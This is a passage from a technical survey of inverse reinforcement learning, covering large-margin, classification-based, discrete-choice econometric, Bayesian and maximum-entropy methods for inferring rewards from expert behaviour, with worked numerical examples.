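$$w \cdot \mu_i(\pi_i^E) + \zeta_i \;\ge\; \max_\pi \big[\, w \cdot \mu_i(\pi) + L_i(\pi) \,\big].$$

A near miss may score almost as well as the expert's route, while a very different route must score much worse. The slack $\zeta_i$ permits violations at a price. In its simplest form, the method minimises the average slack plus a penalty on large weights:

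$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \max_\pi \big[\, w \cdot \mu_i(\pi) + L_i(\pi) \,\big] - w \cdot \mu_i(\pi_i^E) \Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

There are usually far too many policies to compare one by one. But because the loss adds up over steps, the algorithm can add each penalty to the reward for the same state and action and give the total to an ordinary planner. This is loss-augmented planning. The planner receives a bonus for departing from the expert, so it finds the policy $\pi_i^*$ that most seriously violates the margin. The weights then move towards the expert's feature expectations and away from that policy's:

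$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \Big( \lambda w + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ \mu_i(\pi_i^*) - \mu_i(\pi_i^E) \big] \Big).$$

The bracketed term is a subgradient, which replaces the gradient where the maximum switches from one policy to another and the objective has a kink.

In the two-step example, suppose each action has its own feature and "leave" and "quit" each carry a penalty of 1, which the loss-augmented planner adds to their rewards as a bonus. The weights start at zero, the step size is one half, and the penalty on large weights is ignored. The planner first chooses to leave, which is worth 1, over continuing and quitting, worth 0.9. The update changes the weights on "leave", "continue" and "collect" to −0.5, 0.5 and 0.45. The planner then chooses to continue and quit, which is worth 1.4 with the bonus, so the next update raises "collect" to 0.9 and lowers "quit" to −0.45. On the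 third round the planner continues and collects despite the bonus for quitting, and learning stops. The learned rewards reproduce the expert's behaviour, but they penalise leaving, as in one of the apprenticeship learning runs.

With a small constant step size, the weights approach the optimum quickly but may stop short of it. Steps that shrink as $1/t$ reach it, but more slowly. Ratliff and colleagues also analysed a robot that receives its $n$ planning problems one at a time and sees the correct route after each attempt. If some weights $w^*$ satisfy every margin and the features have length at most 1, then a suitable $\lambda$ keeps the robot's total loss below $\lVert w^* \rVert \sqrt{n(1+\ln n)}$, so its average loss per problem shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

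"Maximum Margin Planning" tested the method on route planning with A*, a standard search for the cheapest path. Features came from the colours of a satellite image, and each training run used a single demonstrated route. One route followed a road and another kept to the trees. On a different part of the map, the planner chose a route along the road after the first demonstration and one through the trees after the second.

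Another test used laser readings from a helicopter to compare maximum margin planning with a classifier that predicted the next move from local features and the direction of the goal. The classifier typically predicted 70 to 85 per cent of moves correctly, but its routes matched the expert's poorly. A regression trained on hand-labelled costs also did worse than maximum margin planning, although the person who labelled them had already seen the method's cost maps.

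Abbeel and Ng's method has to match the expert's feature expectations, which Ratliff and colleagues considered a strong requirement. Their own method requires less. They aimed to reproduce the expert's behaviour, whether or not the expert had a real reward.

Maximum margin planning updates the weights of a cost function without observing rewards. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) describes the policy as the result of minimum-cost planning with the learned costs. The planner may compute values, but the algorithm doesn't keep them. The algorithm also has to solve a forward problem for every map at every update. Later papers sometimes call the method "large-margin Q-learning", which is misleading because Q-learning updates estimates of action values from observed rewards.

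### Reading classifier scores as action values

The planner becomes unnecessary if the margin applies to single actions. Piot and colleagues trace this step to work that Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa published in 2007. The learner fits a score $q(s,a)$ to the expert's recorded choices $a_i$ in states $s_i$ by minimising the large-margin loss

$$J(q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \max_a \big[\, q(s_i,a) + l(s_i,a) \,\big] - q(s_i,a_i) \Big).$$

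The margin $l$ is usually 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action. A state adds nothing to the loss if the expert's action scores at least 1 more than every other action. Otherwise, it adds 1 plus the highest score among the other actions, minus the score of the expert's action. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest score.

This is behavioural cloning by classification, and an error bound for it does exist. Let $\epsilon$ be the fraction of the expert's decisions that the classifier gets wrong. Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Learning from Demonstrations*, a comparison of classification with inverse reinforcement learning from 2013, prove that in the states the expert typically visits, the classifier's policy $\pi_C$ falls short of the expert's by at most

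$$\mathbb{E}\big[ V^{\pi_E} - V^{\pi_C} \big] \le \frac{2 \lVert r \rVert_\infty}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \epsilon,$$

where $\lVert r \rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute reward. The bound holds for any reward, so the learner doesn't need to know the expert's. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, a classification error of 1 per cent could lose up to 2 units of value, when the highest possible value is 10. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the effective number of steps, so the loss grows with its square.

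A classifier that scores actions and picks the highest-scoring one has the same form as an agent that acts on an action-value function. Its scores are the optimal action values for some reward, by the inverse Bellman argument. The large-margin loss gives little reason to expect that reward to be sensible, though, because it compares scores only within a state. Adding the same number to every score in one state changes neither the loss nor the policy.

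Suppose the scores in the two-step example are 0 for "continue" and "collect" and −1 for "leave" and "quit". Adding 10 to both scores in the second state gives 10 for "collect" and 9 for "quit", which doesn't change the classifier's choices. But the inverse Bellman operator then gives a reward of 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9 for continuing, instead of 0. Classification provides no basis for choosing between the two versions, because it doesn't use the fact that continuing leads to the second state.

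Edouard Klein, Bilal Piot, Matthieu Geist and Olivier Pietquin developed three methods that bring this information back without repeatedly solving the forward problem.

### SCIRL: feature expectations as the classifier's features

In 2012, Klein, Geist and colleagues introduced SCIRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*. They assume the reward is linear in known features, $R_\theta(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s)$. The expert's action values are then $\theta \cdot \mu^E(s,a)$, where $\mu^E(s,a)$ are the feature expectations of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert afterwards.

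The same weights appear in the reward and in the action values. SCIRL therefore gives the classifier an estimate $\hat\mu^E(s,a)$ as its features and trains it to pick the expert's actions. The classifier's score is then an action value by construction, and its learned weights $\theta$ define the reward. Any classifier with linear scores will do, but Klein and colleagues used the large-margin loss with a penalty on the weights:

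$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \max_a \big[\, \theta \cdot \hat\mu^E(s_i,a) + l(s_i,a) \,\big] - \theta \cdot \hat\mu^E(s_i,a_i) \Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The method works the same way with features of actions. With one feature per action in the two-step example, "leave" has feature expectations $(1,0,0,0)$ and "continue" has $(0,1,0.9,0)$, because the expert goes on to collect. "Collect" and "quit" have only their own features. The smallest weights that give a margin of 1 in both states are about −0.23 for "leave", 0.23 for "continue", 0.60 for "collect" and −0.40 for "quit". A very small penalty $\lambda$ selects these weights.

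The resulting action values are −0.23, 0.77, 0.60 and −0.40. "Continue" gets credit for the later reward, which an ordinary classifier could not give it. But leaving and quitting each come out exactly 1 worse than the expert's action, when the true gaps are 0.8 and 2. The weight penalty has reduced both gaps to the margin that the designer chose, so they show only which action the expert preferred.

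SCIRL needs the expert's states and actions, plus the feature expectations $\mu^E$ for every available action in those states. Each component of $\mu^E$ is the expert's action-value function for a reward equal to one feature, so any method of evaluating a fixed policy can estimate it. If the transition probabilities are known, the learner solves one set of linear equations. With a simulator, it can try each action, then follow the expert's policy and average the results. It can also use recorded transitions if they include some non-expert actions.

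When only expert data is available, Klein and colleagues propose estimating the feature expectations of the expert's action from the rest of the recorded trajectory, then multiplying them by $\gamma$ to estimate those of every other action. This heuristic treats a wrong action as a one-step delay before the expert's action takes effect. It gives all the wrong actions in a state the same value, so it cannot distinguish a harmless mistake from a disastrous one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap in value between the expert's action and any other is a tenth of the value of the expert's action. A margin of 1 then requires a value of at least 10 in every demonstrated state, which mostly pushes the classifier toward putting reward wherever the expert goes.

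The main theorem bounds how far the expert falls short of optimal for the inferred reward $R_\theta$:

$$0 \le \mathbb{E}\big[ V^*_\theta - V^{\pi_E}_\theta \big] \le \frac{C_f}{1-\gamma} \left( \bar\epsilon_Q + \epsilon_c\, \frac{2\gamma \lVert R_\theta \rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma} \right).$$

The average is over the states the expert typically visits, and $\epsilon_c$ is the classification error there. The term $\bar\epsilon_Q$ measures the error in the action values that comes from estimating the feature expectations. The coefficient $C_f$ is at least 1 and is large when other policies can often reach states that the expert rarely visits. With exact feature expectations and a perfect classifier, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

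A reward of zero would satisfy this bound trivially. Klein and colleagues argue that a classifier is very unlikely to return it, because a classifier with all its weights at zero would have to choose actions at random. The theorem shows that the expert does well under the inferred reward, but not that an agent optimising the inferred reward does well under the expert's true one.

They tested SCIRL on a simulated three-lane motorway called Highway. The expert was rewarded for speed, penalised for driving off the road and penalised more for collisions. The learner had 729 features, one for each combination of the car's position and speed and the position of the nearest other car. SCIRL used the expert-only heuristic and between 9 and 400 recorded transitions. They compared it with a classifier that did not use feature expectations and with the projection variant of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm,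 which had the exact model and ran for 70 rounds.

After about 100 transitions, SCIRL matched the projection variant, and both came close to the expert. The classifier did worse with 400 transitions than SCIRL did with about ten. SCIRL ran roughly a hundred times faster than the projection variant, though turning its reward into a policy still requires solving the forward problem once.

### When the inferred reward helps

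In 2013, Piot and colleagues compared the SCIRL theorem with the bound for plain classification and found no theoretical case for SCIRL, because its bound has the additional error $\bar\epsilon_Q$ and the coefficient $C_f$, which may be large. However, the classification bound concerns the expert's true reward, while the SCIRL bound concerns the inferred reward, so a looser bound for SCIRL doesn't show that its agent will perform worse.

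They therefore ran experiments on Garnets, randomly generated decision problems with a chosen number of states, actions and possible next states. They used 100 Garnets of 50 to 100 states and trained on one expert trajectory at a time, of up to 500 steps. The baselines were a large-margin classifier, SCIRL and relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which also uses trajectories from a random policy. They used the exact transitions to convert the rewards from the two inverse methods into policies.

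The results depended on the hidden reward. When every state-action pair had its own random reward, the classifier did better as the data grew. When only a few pairs carried rewards, the inverse methods improved and the classifier got slightly worse. The inverse methods did best when the reward depended only on the state. Piot and colleagues suggest that a reward for every action makes the immediate choice matter most, so there is little to gain from reasoning about later states. With a sparse reward, a wrong action can lead the agent away from the few rewards available.

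They then changed the transition probabilities but kept each action's set of possible next states. With sparse or state-only rewards and enough data, the inverse methods beat a perfect copy of the expert's original policy, which is the best that cloning could have achieved. With dense random rewards, the original policy remained nearly optimal and the classifier was still the better choice.

### CSI: classification followed by regression

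SCIRL requires feature expectations before the classifier can start. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the order. Their method, CSI, first trains any score-based classifier on the expert's choices. It then reads the scores as optimal action values and computes the reward they imply on each recorded transition:

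$$\hat r_j = q(s_j,a_j) - \gamma \max_a q(s'_j,a).$$

A regression model fits these numbers as a function of state and action, and its output is the reward. Each $\hat r_j$ depends on which next state happened to follow, so the regression averages over similar transitions. This estimates the inverse Bellman operator without a transition model.

Each step uses standard supervised learning, with its own loss. Klein (2013) uses support vector machines for the classification and least squares for the regression in *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, the thesis that covers both methods.

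In the two-step example, the scores with the smallest sum of squares that satisfy a margin of 1 are −0.5 for "leave", 0.5 for "continue", 0.5 for "collect" and −0.5 for "quit". The implied reward for continuing is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the rewards for the other three actions equal their scores. If the record includes all four transitions, the regression can recover these rewards, and the expert's behaviour is optimal for them. If it includes only "continue" and "collect", the regression has no examples of the other two actions and might predict any reward for them. CSI therefore needs some non-expert transitions, or a heuristic that fills in the missing rewards.

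Klein and colleagues prove that the expert is near-optimal for the reward that CSI returns. In the simple case of a perfect classifier, the expert is exactly optimal for the reward that the scores imply. If the regression error is at most $\eta$ for every state and action, the value of any policy changes by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. The expert therefore falls short of the best policy by at most $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$, or $20\eta$ with a discount factor of 0.9. As with SCIRL, the guarantee applies to the inferred reward.

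CSI compared well with the leading methods of the time on mountain car and Highway when all of them had only expert transitions and CSI used its heuristic. But CSI doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the classifier's scores. If the classifier adds 10 to both scores in one state, the regression reproduces the strange rewards that result.

### RCAL: a penalty on the implied reward

Reward-regularised classification, or RCAL, addresses that ambiguity while the classifier is learning. Piot and colleagues assume that the expert's reward is zero in most places, and in 2014 they added a penalty on the implied reward to the large-margin loss:

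$$J_{\text{RCAL}}(q) = J(q) + \frac{\lambda}{N_P}\sum_{j=1}^{N_P} \Big| q(s_j,a_j) - \gamma \max_a q(s'_j,a) \Big|.$$

The first term uses the expert's states and actions. The second uses $N_P$ transitions, which include the expert's and may include others from any source. This penalty links the scores in each state to those in the next state, so the learner can no longer shift the scores in one state without affecting the penalty. RCAL outputs the score function, which serves as both an action-value function and a policy. It never has to solve a forward problem, even at the end.

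In the two-step example, suppose the learner has only the expert's two transitions and the margin is 1. Scores of 0 for "continue" and "collect" and −1 for "leave" and "quit" meet the margin exactly in both states, so the large-margin loss is zero. The implied reward is 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0 for continuing and 0 for collecting, so the penalty is also zero, and no other scores can have a lower total. The true action values have a higher total, 0.2 with $\lambda = 0.1$, because their gap of 0.8 in the first state falls short of the margin by 0.2 and the reward of 2 for collecting incurs a penalty.

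The learner has therefore explained the behaviour entirely by giving the alternatives low scores. Scores below −1 for "leave" and "quit" would do equally well, because neither action appears in the penalty. If one transition is added for each of them, the penalty covers all four actions. The scores of −1 then imply rewards of −1, and the absolute rewards add up to 2. Rewards of 1 for collecting and 0.1 for continuing reduce this total to 1.1. The reward for collecting satisfies the margin in the second state and contributes 0.9 to the value of continuing, and the reward for continuing supplies the rest of the margin in the first state.

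| | Leave | Continue | Collect | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True action values | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 0 |
| True rewards | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| RCAL scores, expert transitions only | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Implied rewards | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| RCAL scores, all four transitions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Implied rewards | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The last solution is one of several with the same total, all of which put most of the reward on collecting. With non-expert transitions, the rewards therefore explain the behaviour by a good destination instead of bad alternatives, much as they did with the penalty in Ng and Russell's linear program. This is closer to the truth in the example because the true reward for collecting is large. The reward for leaving is still missing, and an agent that replanned with these rewards after somebody locked the door would still continue.

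With random transitions and enough data, the sampled penalty can only overestimate the implied reward, so a small penalty still guarantees a small reward. Piot and colleagues do not bound the resulting policy's performance.

They trained RCAL by boosting, which builds the score function from many small decision trees, so the designer doesn't have to choose features. In each round, the algorithm works out which scores should change and in which direction. The expert's action should score higher and the strongest competing action lower, while the two scores in each penalised transition should move to bring the implied reward closer to zero. The algorithm then fits a small classification tree to predict these directions from the state and action, and adds a multiple of the tree to the current scores.

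On Highway, the expert supplied five trajectories of varying length. With no other data, RCAL did better than the same boosted classifier without the penalty. SCIRL and relative entropy performed poorly because least-squares policy iteration, which had to turn their rewards into policies, did not converge on so little data. SCIRL had succeeded with expert data in the 2012 test because the evaluation computed an optimal policy for its reward.

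Piot and colleagues then added 100 random trajectories of ten steps each. Policy iteration now converged, and SCIRL reached about the same final performance as RCAL but needed more demonstrations. Both did much better than the classifier. RCAL used 30 trees, while SCIRL used 3,645 features, one for each combination of the 729 state features and five actions.

Piot and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 Garnets with up to 100,000 states, in which each action led to a cluster of neighbouring states. With expert data alone, RCAL had a slight advantage over the boosted classifier. With the random trajectories added, it was clearly better than every other method. The random trajectories contain no information about what the expert wants, so the improvement must come from their information about the transitions. The test suited RCAL's main assumption of sparse rewards, because only a tenth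 of the states carried a reward. They did not test RCAL on the dense rewards that had favoured plain classification a year earlier.

### Training with differences of convex functions

The large-margin loss is convex, so gradient methods cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The RCAL penalty is not convex, as the two-step example shows. With the score for "continue" fixed at 1, the implied reward for continuing is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 whether the scores for "collect" and "quit" are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. Halfway between, with both at 0.5, it rises to 0.55. A convex function could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

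Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2016), in *Difference of Convex Functions Programming Applied to Control with Expert Data*, use the fact that the penalty is the difference of two convex functions. For any numbers $f$ and $g$,

$$|f - g| = 2\max(f,g) - (f+g).$$

Here $f$ is the discounted value of the next state and $g$ is the score of the current action. When the scores are linear in their parameters, both are convex, and so are $2\max(f,g)$ and $f+g$. The algorithm replaces the subtracted part with its tangent at the current parameters. This gives a convex function that is never below the true objective and equals it at the current parameters, so minimising it cannot increase the true objective. The algorithm then takes a new tangent and repeats. Under mild conditions it reaches a local minimum in finitely many rounds, although not necessarily the global one.

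They compared this procedure with direct gradient descent on ten Garnets with 100 states, five actions and deterministic transitions. Both methods started from zero and made 100 gradient updates, which the new procedure divided into ten rounds of ten. The new procedure produced the better policy in 86.6 per cent of 2,000 runs. Because the test used so few updates and only one step size, it cannot show whether the procedure reaches a better final solution or just makes faster early progress.

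The same paper tries the procedure on a loss that replaces the penalty with a Bellman error computed from observed rewards, but the procedure brought little improvement there. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations later combined a margin and a Bellman error in a similar way.

### Noisy experts

All these methods can tolerate some inconsistent demonstrations. Slack in maximum margin planning, or a positive large-margin loss, lets the learner disagree with the expert, with a penalty. But a small calculation supports the critics' objection that a margin treats a noisy expert's choices as clearly better than the alternatives.

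Suppose an expert in the second state collects 70 per cent of the time and quits 30 per cent of the time. Let $g$ be the score of "collect" minus the score of "quit". With a margin of 1, the average loss is

$$0.7\,\max(0,\, 1-g) + 0.3\,\max(0,\, 1+g).$$

The loss falls as the gap $g$ rises to 1 and increases after that, so the best gap is exactly 1, whether the expert collects 55 or 95 per cent of the time. The learner finds which action the expert chooses more often and sets the gap to the designer's margin. Softmax models of choice also use how often the expert chooses each action.

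## Noisy choices as evidence about action values: economics from 1987, machine learning from 2007

An expert that collects 70 per cent of the time and quits the other 30 per cent shows a preference for collecting. If the noise in its choices follows a known distribution, the frequencies also show how much better collecting is. Economists worked out this calculation in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and machine learning researchers arrived at nearly the same model between 2007 and 2010.

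### Shocks that only the agent sees

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. According to Iskhakov's notebook on the model, each bus came in once a month, and Zurcher chose between ordinary maintenance and replacing the engine. Rust wanted to infer the costs behind those choices.

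In an ordinary Markov decision process, the optimal policy takes the same action whenever a state recurs, unless two actions tie, so it cannot explain two different decisions at the same mileage. Rust assumed that Zurcher saw things missing from the data. In his model, each action $a$ has an extra payoff $\varepsilon(a)$, called a shock, which the agent sees before choosing and the observer never sees. The agent picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, so its choice follows a fixed rule but looks random to the observer.

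Rust drew the shocks independently for every action and month from a Gumbel distribution, also called the type 1 extreme value distribution, with mean zero. This distribution makes the algebra easy, as Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows. With shocks of scale 1, the probability that the best total payoff is at most $x$ is

$$\prod_a \exp\left(-e^{Q(s,a)-x-c}\right) = \exp\left(-e^{-x-c}\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\right),$$

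where $c \approx 0.577$ is the constant that gives the shocks a mean of zero. The right-hand side describes another Gumbel distribution, and its mean is $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. A similar integral gives the probability that each action wins. For shocks of scale $\sigma$ it is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}.$$

This is softmax choice, which economists call multinomial logit. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and as $\sigma$ grows, its choices become nearly uniform. Only the ratio $Q/\sigma$ affects the choices, so researchers usually set $\sigma$ to 1 and measure rewards in units of $\sigma$.

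### Soft action values

The shocks also change the value of the future. When the agent reaches the next state, it will see new shocks and choose the best total there, so the expected value of arriving is the mean from the calculation above. Putting that mean in place of the maximum gives the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}.$$

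The solution to this equation is the soft action-value function. The log-sum-exp is at least the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Kang proves that the right-hand side is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, so each reward function has exactly one soft $Q$, just as it has exactly one hard $Q$.

In the two-step example, nothing follows "leave", "collect" or "quit", so their soft values equal their rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The soft value of the second state is $\log(e^2 + e^0) = 2.127$, so the soft value of "continue" is 0.9 × 2.127 = 1.914. The softmax agent therefore collects with probability 0.881 and continues with probability 0.714.

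The second state is worth more than the reward of 2 for collecting because the agent can respond to its shocks. The agent earns an average reward of 0.881 × 2 = 1.762 there. The other 0.365 of the state's value is the average shock attached to the action it picks, which is positive because the agent quits only when the shocks favour quitting by more than 2.

### From frequencies to differences in Q

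The softmax formula has the same denominator for every action in a state. It cancels when an observer divides one choice probability by another, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used this inversion in 1993 to estimate models like Rust's. Inverse action-value iteration, a machine learning method from 2020, also relies on it. In the example, log(0.8808/0.1192) = 2 and log(0.7139/0.2861) = 0.914. The observer has recovered both differences in soft action value from choices alone, whereas SCIRL reduced both to the designer's margin.

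The inversion gives only the differences between action values within a state. An observer needs an extra assumption, such as a known reward for one action, to fix the level of those values in each state.

It also needs enough visits to each state. With 1,000 visits to the second state, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.1. With 20 visits, the agent has an 8 per cent chance of collecting every time, which would make the estimate infinite. Large problems have many states that the expert visits rarely or never, so in practice the observer has to pool information across states, usually by assuming a form for the reward.

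### Solving the model repeatedly or once

Rust's estimator, the nested fixed point algorithm, has an outer loop that adjusts the reward parameters $\theta$ to increase the likelihood of the recorded decisions, and an inner loop that solves the soft Bellman equation for each $\theta$. The solution gives the choice probabilities needed to compute the likelihood. The inner loop usually uses Newton's method, which converges in a few steps, but the work in each step grows with the cube of the number of states.

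Rust used the likelihood to test whether Zurcher planned ahead. He compared monthly discount factors of 0.9999 and 0, and concluded that the data clearly rejected 0. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, points out that the p-value was 0.053. After correcting two types of error in the original analysis, he got 0.078. The bus data therefore give only weak evidence that Zurcher considered the future, even though the two discount factors imply very different ways of deciding.

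Hotz and Miller avoided the inner loop by estimating the agent's choice probabilities from the data first. An observer who knows how the agent will choose later can work out what those choices are worth without searching for the best policy. The average shock attached to a chosen action is $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, so the action values split into two parts:

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \theta \cdot \mu^\pi(s,a) + e^\pi(s,a).$$

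Here $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ are the feature expectations after taking action $a$, and $e^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of the later shocks. Neither depends on $\theta$, so with $k$ features the observer solves $k+1$ sets of linear equations once and then fits $\theta$ by ordinary logit.

For "continue" in the two-step example, the feature expectations are 1 for continuing, 0.793 for collecting and 0.107 for quitting, and the shock term is 0.9 × 0.365 = 0.329. The true rewards give 2 × 0.793 + 0.329 = 1.914, as before. SCIRL appeared nearly two decades later and also gives feature expectations to a classifier, but it has no shock term.

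Errors in the estimated choice probabilities carry over into $\theta$, so this shortcut is less precise than Rust's method. According to Rawat and Rust, Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced this loss of precision in 2002 by using the fitted model to compute new choice probabilities and then estimating $\theta$ again. If repeating these steps converges, it gives the same estimate as Rust's nested algorithm with the same likelihood. Su and Judd's 2012 method treats the action values as extra unknowns and imposes the soft Bellman equation as a constraint. Its running time was similar to that of Rust's algorithm when the latter used Newton's method in its inner loop. An earlier comparison had made Su and Judd's method seem much faster because it used a slow solver in that loop.

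### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Softmax choice entered inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge about the reward with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(r \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(r) \prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_r(s,a')}},$$

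where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $p(r)$ is the prior and $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. The transition probabilities cancel out of the likelihood, but the learner still needs them to compute $Q^*_r$.

Repeating the same demonstration is now informative. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the observer considers only the true rewards and all-zero rewards, with equal prior probability. The true hard action values give "continue, collect" a probability of 0.690 × 0.881 = 0.608, while zero rewards give it 0.25. One demonstration raises the probability of the true rewards to 71 per cent, and five identical ones raise it to 99 per cent. Doubling the true rewards would fit these demonstrations even better, giving each a probability of 0.817, so the prior has to limit the size of the rewards until the expert makes some less likely choices.

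No simple formula describes the full posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, repeatedly changes the reward a little, solves the forward problem to get the new action values, and accepts or rejects the change according to its posterior probability. It may have to solve the forward problem thousands of times.

### Neu and Szepesvári's gradient method

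Gergely Neu and Csaba Szepesvári also published a method in 2007, in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*. They looked for a single reward whose softmax policy reproduces the expert's choice frequencies, and minimised

$$J(\theta) = \sum_s \hat\mu_E(s) \sum_a \big( \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \hat\pi_E(a \mid s) \big)^2.$$

Here $\hat\pi_E$ are the expert's observed frequencies, $\hat\mu_E(s)$ measures how often it visited state $s$, and $\pi_\theta$ applies the softmax to hard action values.

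The gradient requires the derivative of each optimal action value with respect to each reward weight. That derivative is the expected discounted total of the corresponding feature when the agent takes the action and then acts optimally. In the two-step example, slightly raising the reward for collecting raises the value of "continue" by 0.9 times as much if collecting is already better than quitting, and has no effect if quitting is better.

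At a tie, the value has a kink and no ordinary derivative, so Neu and Szepesvári used subdifferentials, which generalise derivatives to such points. Because many different parameters produce the same policy, they also used natural gradients, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters.

### Maximum entropy methods

Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached softmax choice from a different starting point in 2008, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Abbeel and Ng had shown that matching the expert's feature expectations is enough to match its performance, but many policies or mixtures of policies can match those expectations. Ziebart and colleagues chose the matching distribution over paths with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness, which adds no preference between paths beyond what the matching requires. When transitions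 are deterministic, this distribution gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

The 2008 model handles random transitions less well because its entropy includes the randomness of the environment, which the agent doesn't control. If the model weights the exponential of reward by the transition probabilities, a fair gamble between rewards of 2 and −2 counts as much as a certain reward of about 1.3. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues replaced this measure with causal entropy, which includes only the randomness in the agent's choices:

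$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left(-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu(\pi) = \mu_E.$$

Each matching condition has a Lagrange multiplier, and these multipliers are the reward weights $\theta$. For fixed weights, the agent in each state chooses probabilities $q_a$ that maximise $\sum_a q_a Q(s,a) - \sum_a q_a \log q_a$. Setting the derivative to zero makes $q_a$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the maximum is $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Rust's model has the same softmax choices and soft Bellman equation.

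Kang proves that when their noise scales match, the two models give identical action values and distributions over trajectories, so an observer cannot use states and actions to tell them apart. In Rust's model, choices look noisy because the agent responds to things the observer cannot see, while in Ziebart's they are noisy because the agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust find Ziebart's explanation odd as a description of people, who have no obvious reason to care about the entropy of their own behaviour.

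The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights is the expert's feature expectations minus the model's. The algorithm therefore repeats three steps:

1. Work backwards through the soft Bellman equation to get $Q_\theta$ and the softmax policy.
2. Work forwards through the transitions to get that policy's feature expectations.
3. Raise the weights of features that the expert collects more than the model does, and lower the others.

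Suppose the expert in the two-step example is the softmax agent, each action has its own feature, and all weights start at zero. The model initially continues 65 per cent of the time, even without rewards, because the second state offers a choice between two shocks. There it collects and quits equally often. The expert collects much more often, so the first update raises the weight for collecting most and lowers the weight for quitting.

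With enough small steps, the estimated rewards settle at 0.04 for "leave", −0.04 for "continue", 0.98 for "collect" and −1.02 for "quit". They reproduce the expert's choice probabilities and both differences in action value exactly, but they are not the true rewards. If someone locks the door to the second state, under these rewards the agent would leave 52 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 73 per cent.

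Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method on Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes. On average, its predicted route matched 78.8 per cent of the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3 per cent for a softmax model of single actions like Ramachandran and Amir's. Maximum margin planning matched 75.3 per cent, and choosing the fastest route matched 72.4 per cent.

### Hard or soft values inside the softmax

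The Bayesian method and the maximum entropy method both turn action values into probabilities with the softmax formula, but they use different action values.

| Action | Hard value | Probability from hard values | Soft value | Probability from soft values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 | 0.310 | 1 | 0.286 |
| Continue | 1.8 | 0.690 | 1.914 | 0.714 |
| Collect | 2 | 0.881 | 2 | 0.881 |
| Quit | 0 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.119 |

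Ramachandran and Amir's expert makes random mistakes but evaluates each action as if it will make no mistakes later. The soft model is consistent over time, since the agent's action values account for its own later behaviour. The two models agree in the second state because no decisions follow it.

The difference between hard and soft values grows with the number of later choices. Suppose a traveller can take a road straight to the destination, or another road that later splits in two, and all three routes have the same total reward. With hard values and no discounting, the two roads have equal value at the start, so the direct route gets a probability of one half and each of the other two gets a quarter. Soft values add log 2 to the value of the road that splits, which gives each route a probability of one third. Rawat and Rust call the hard model's tendency to favour routes with fewer branches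 "label bias".

Using the wrong model also distorts the inferred rewards. Suppose the expert is a softmax agent with soft values, and an observer knows every reward except the one for continuing. From the choice frequencies, the observer infers that "continue" is worth 1.914. An observer using soft values subtracts 0.9 × 2.127 and correctly finds a reward of 0. An observer using hard values subtracts 0.9 × 2 and finds 0.114, because hard values leave out the value of later flexibility, which the observer then counts as immediate reward.

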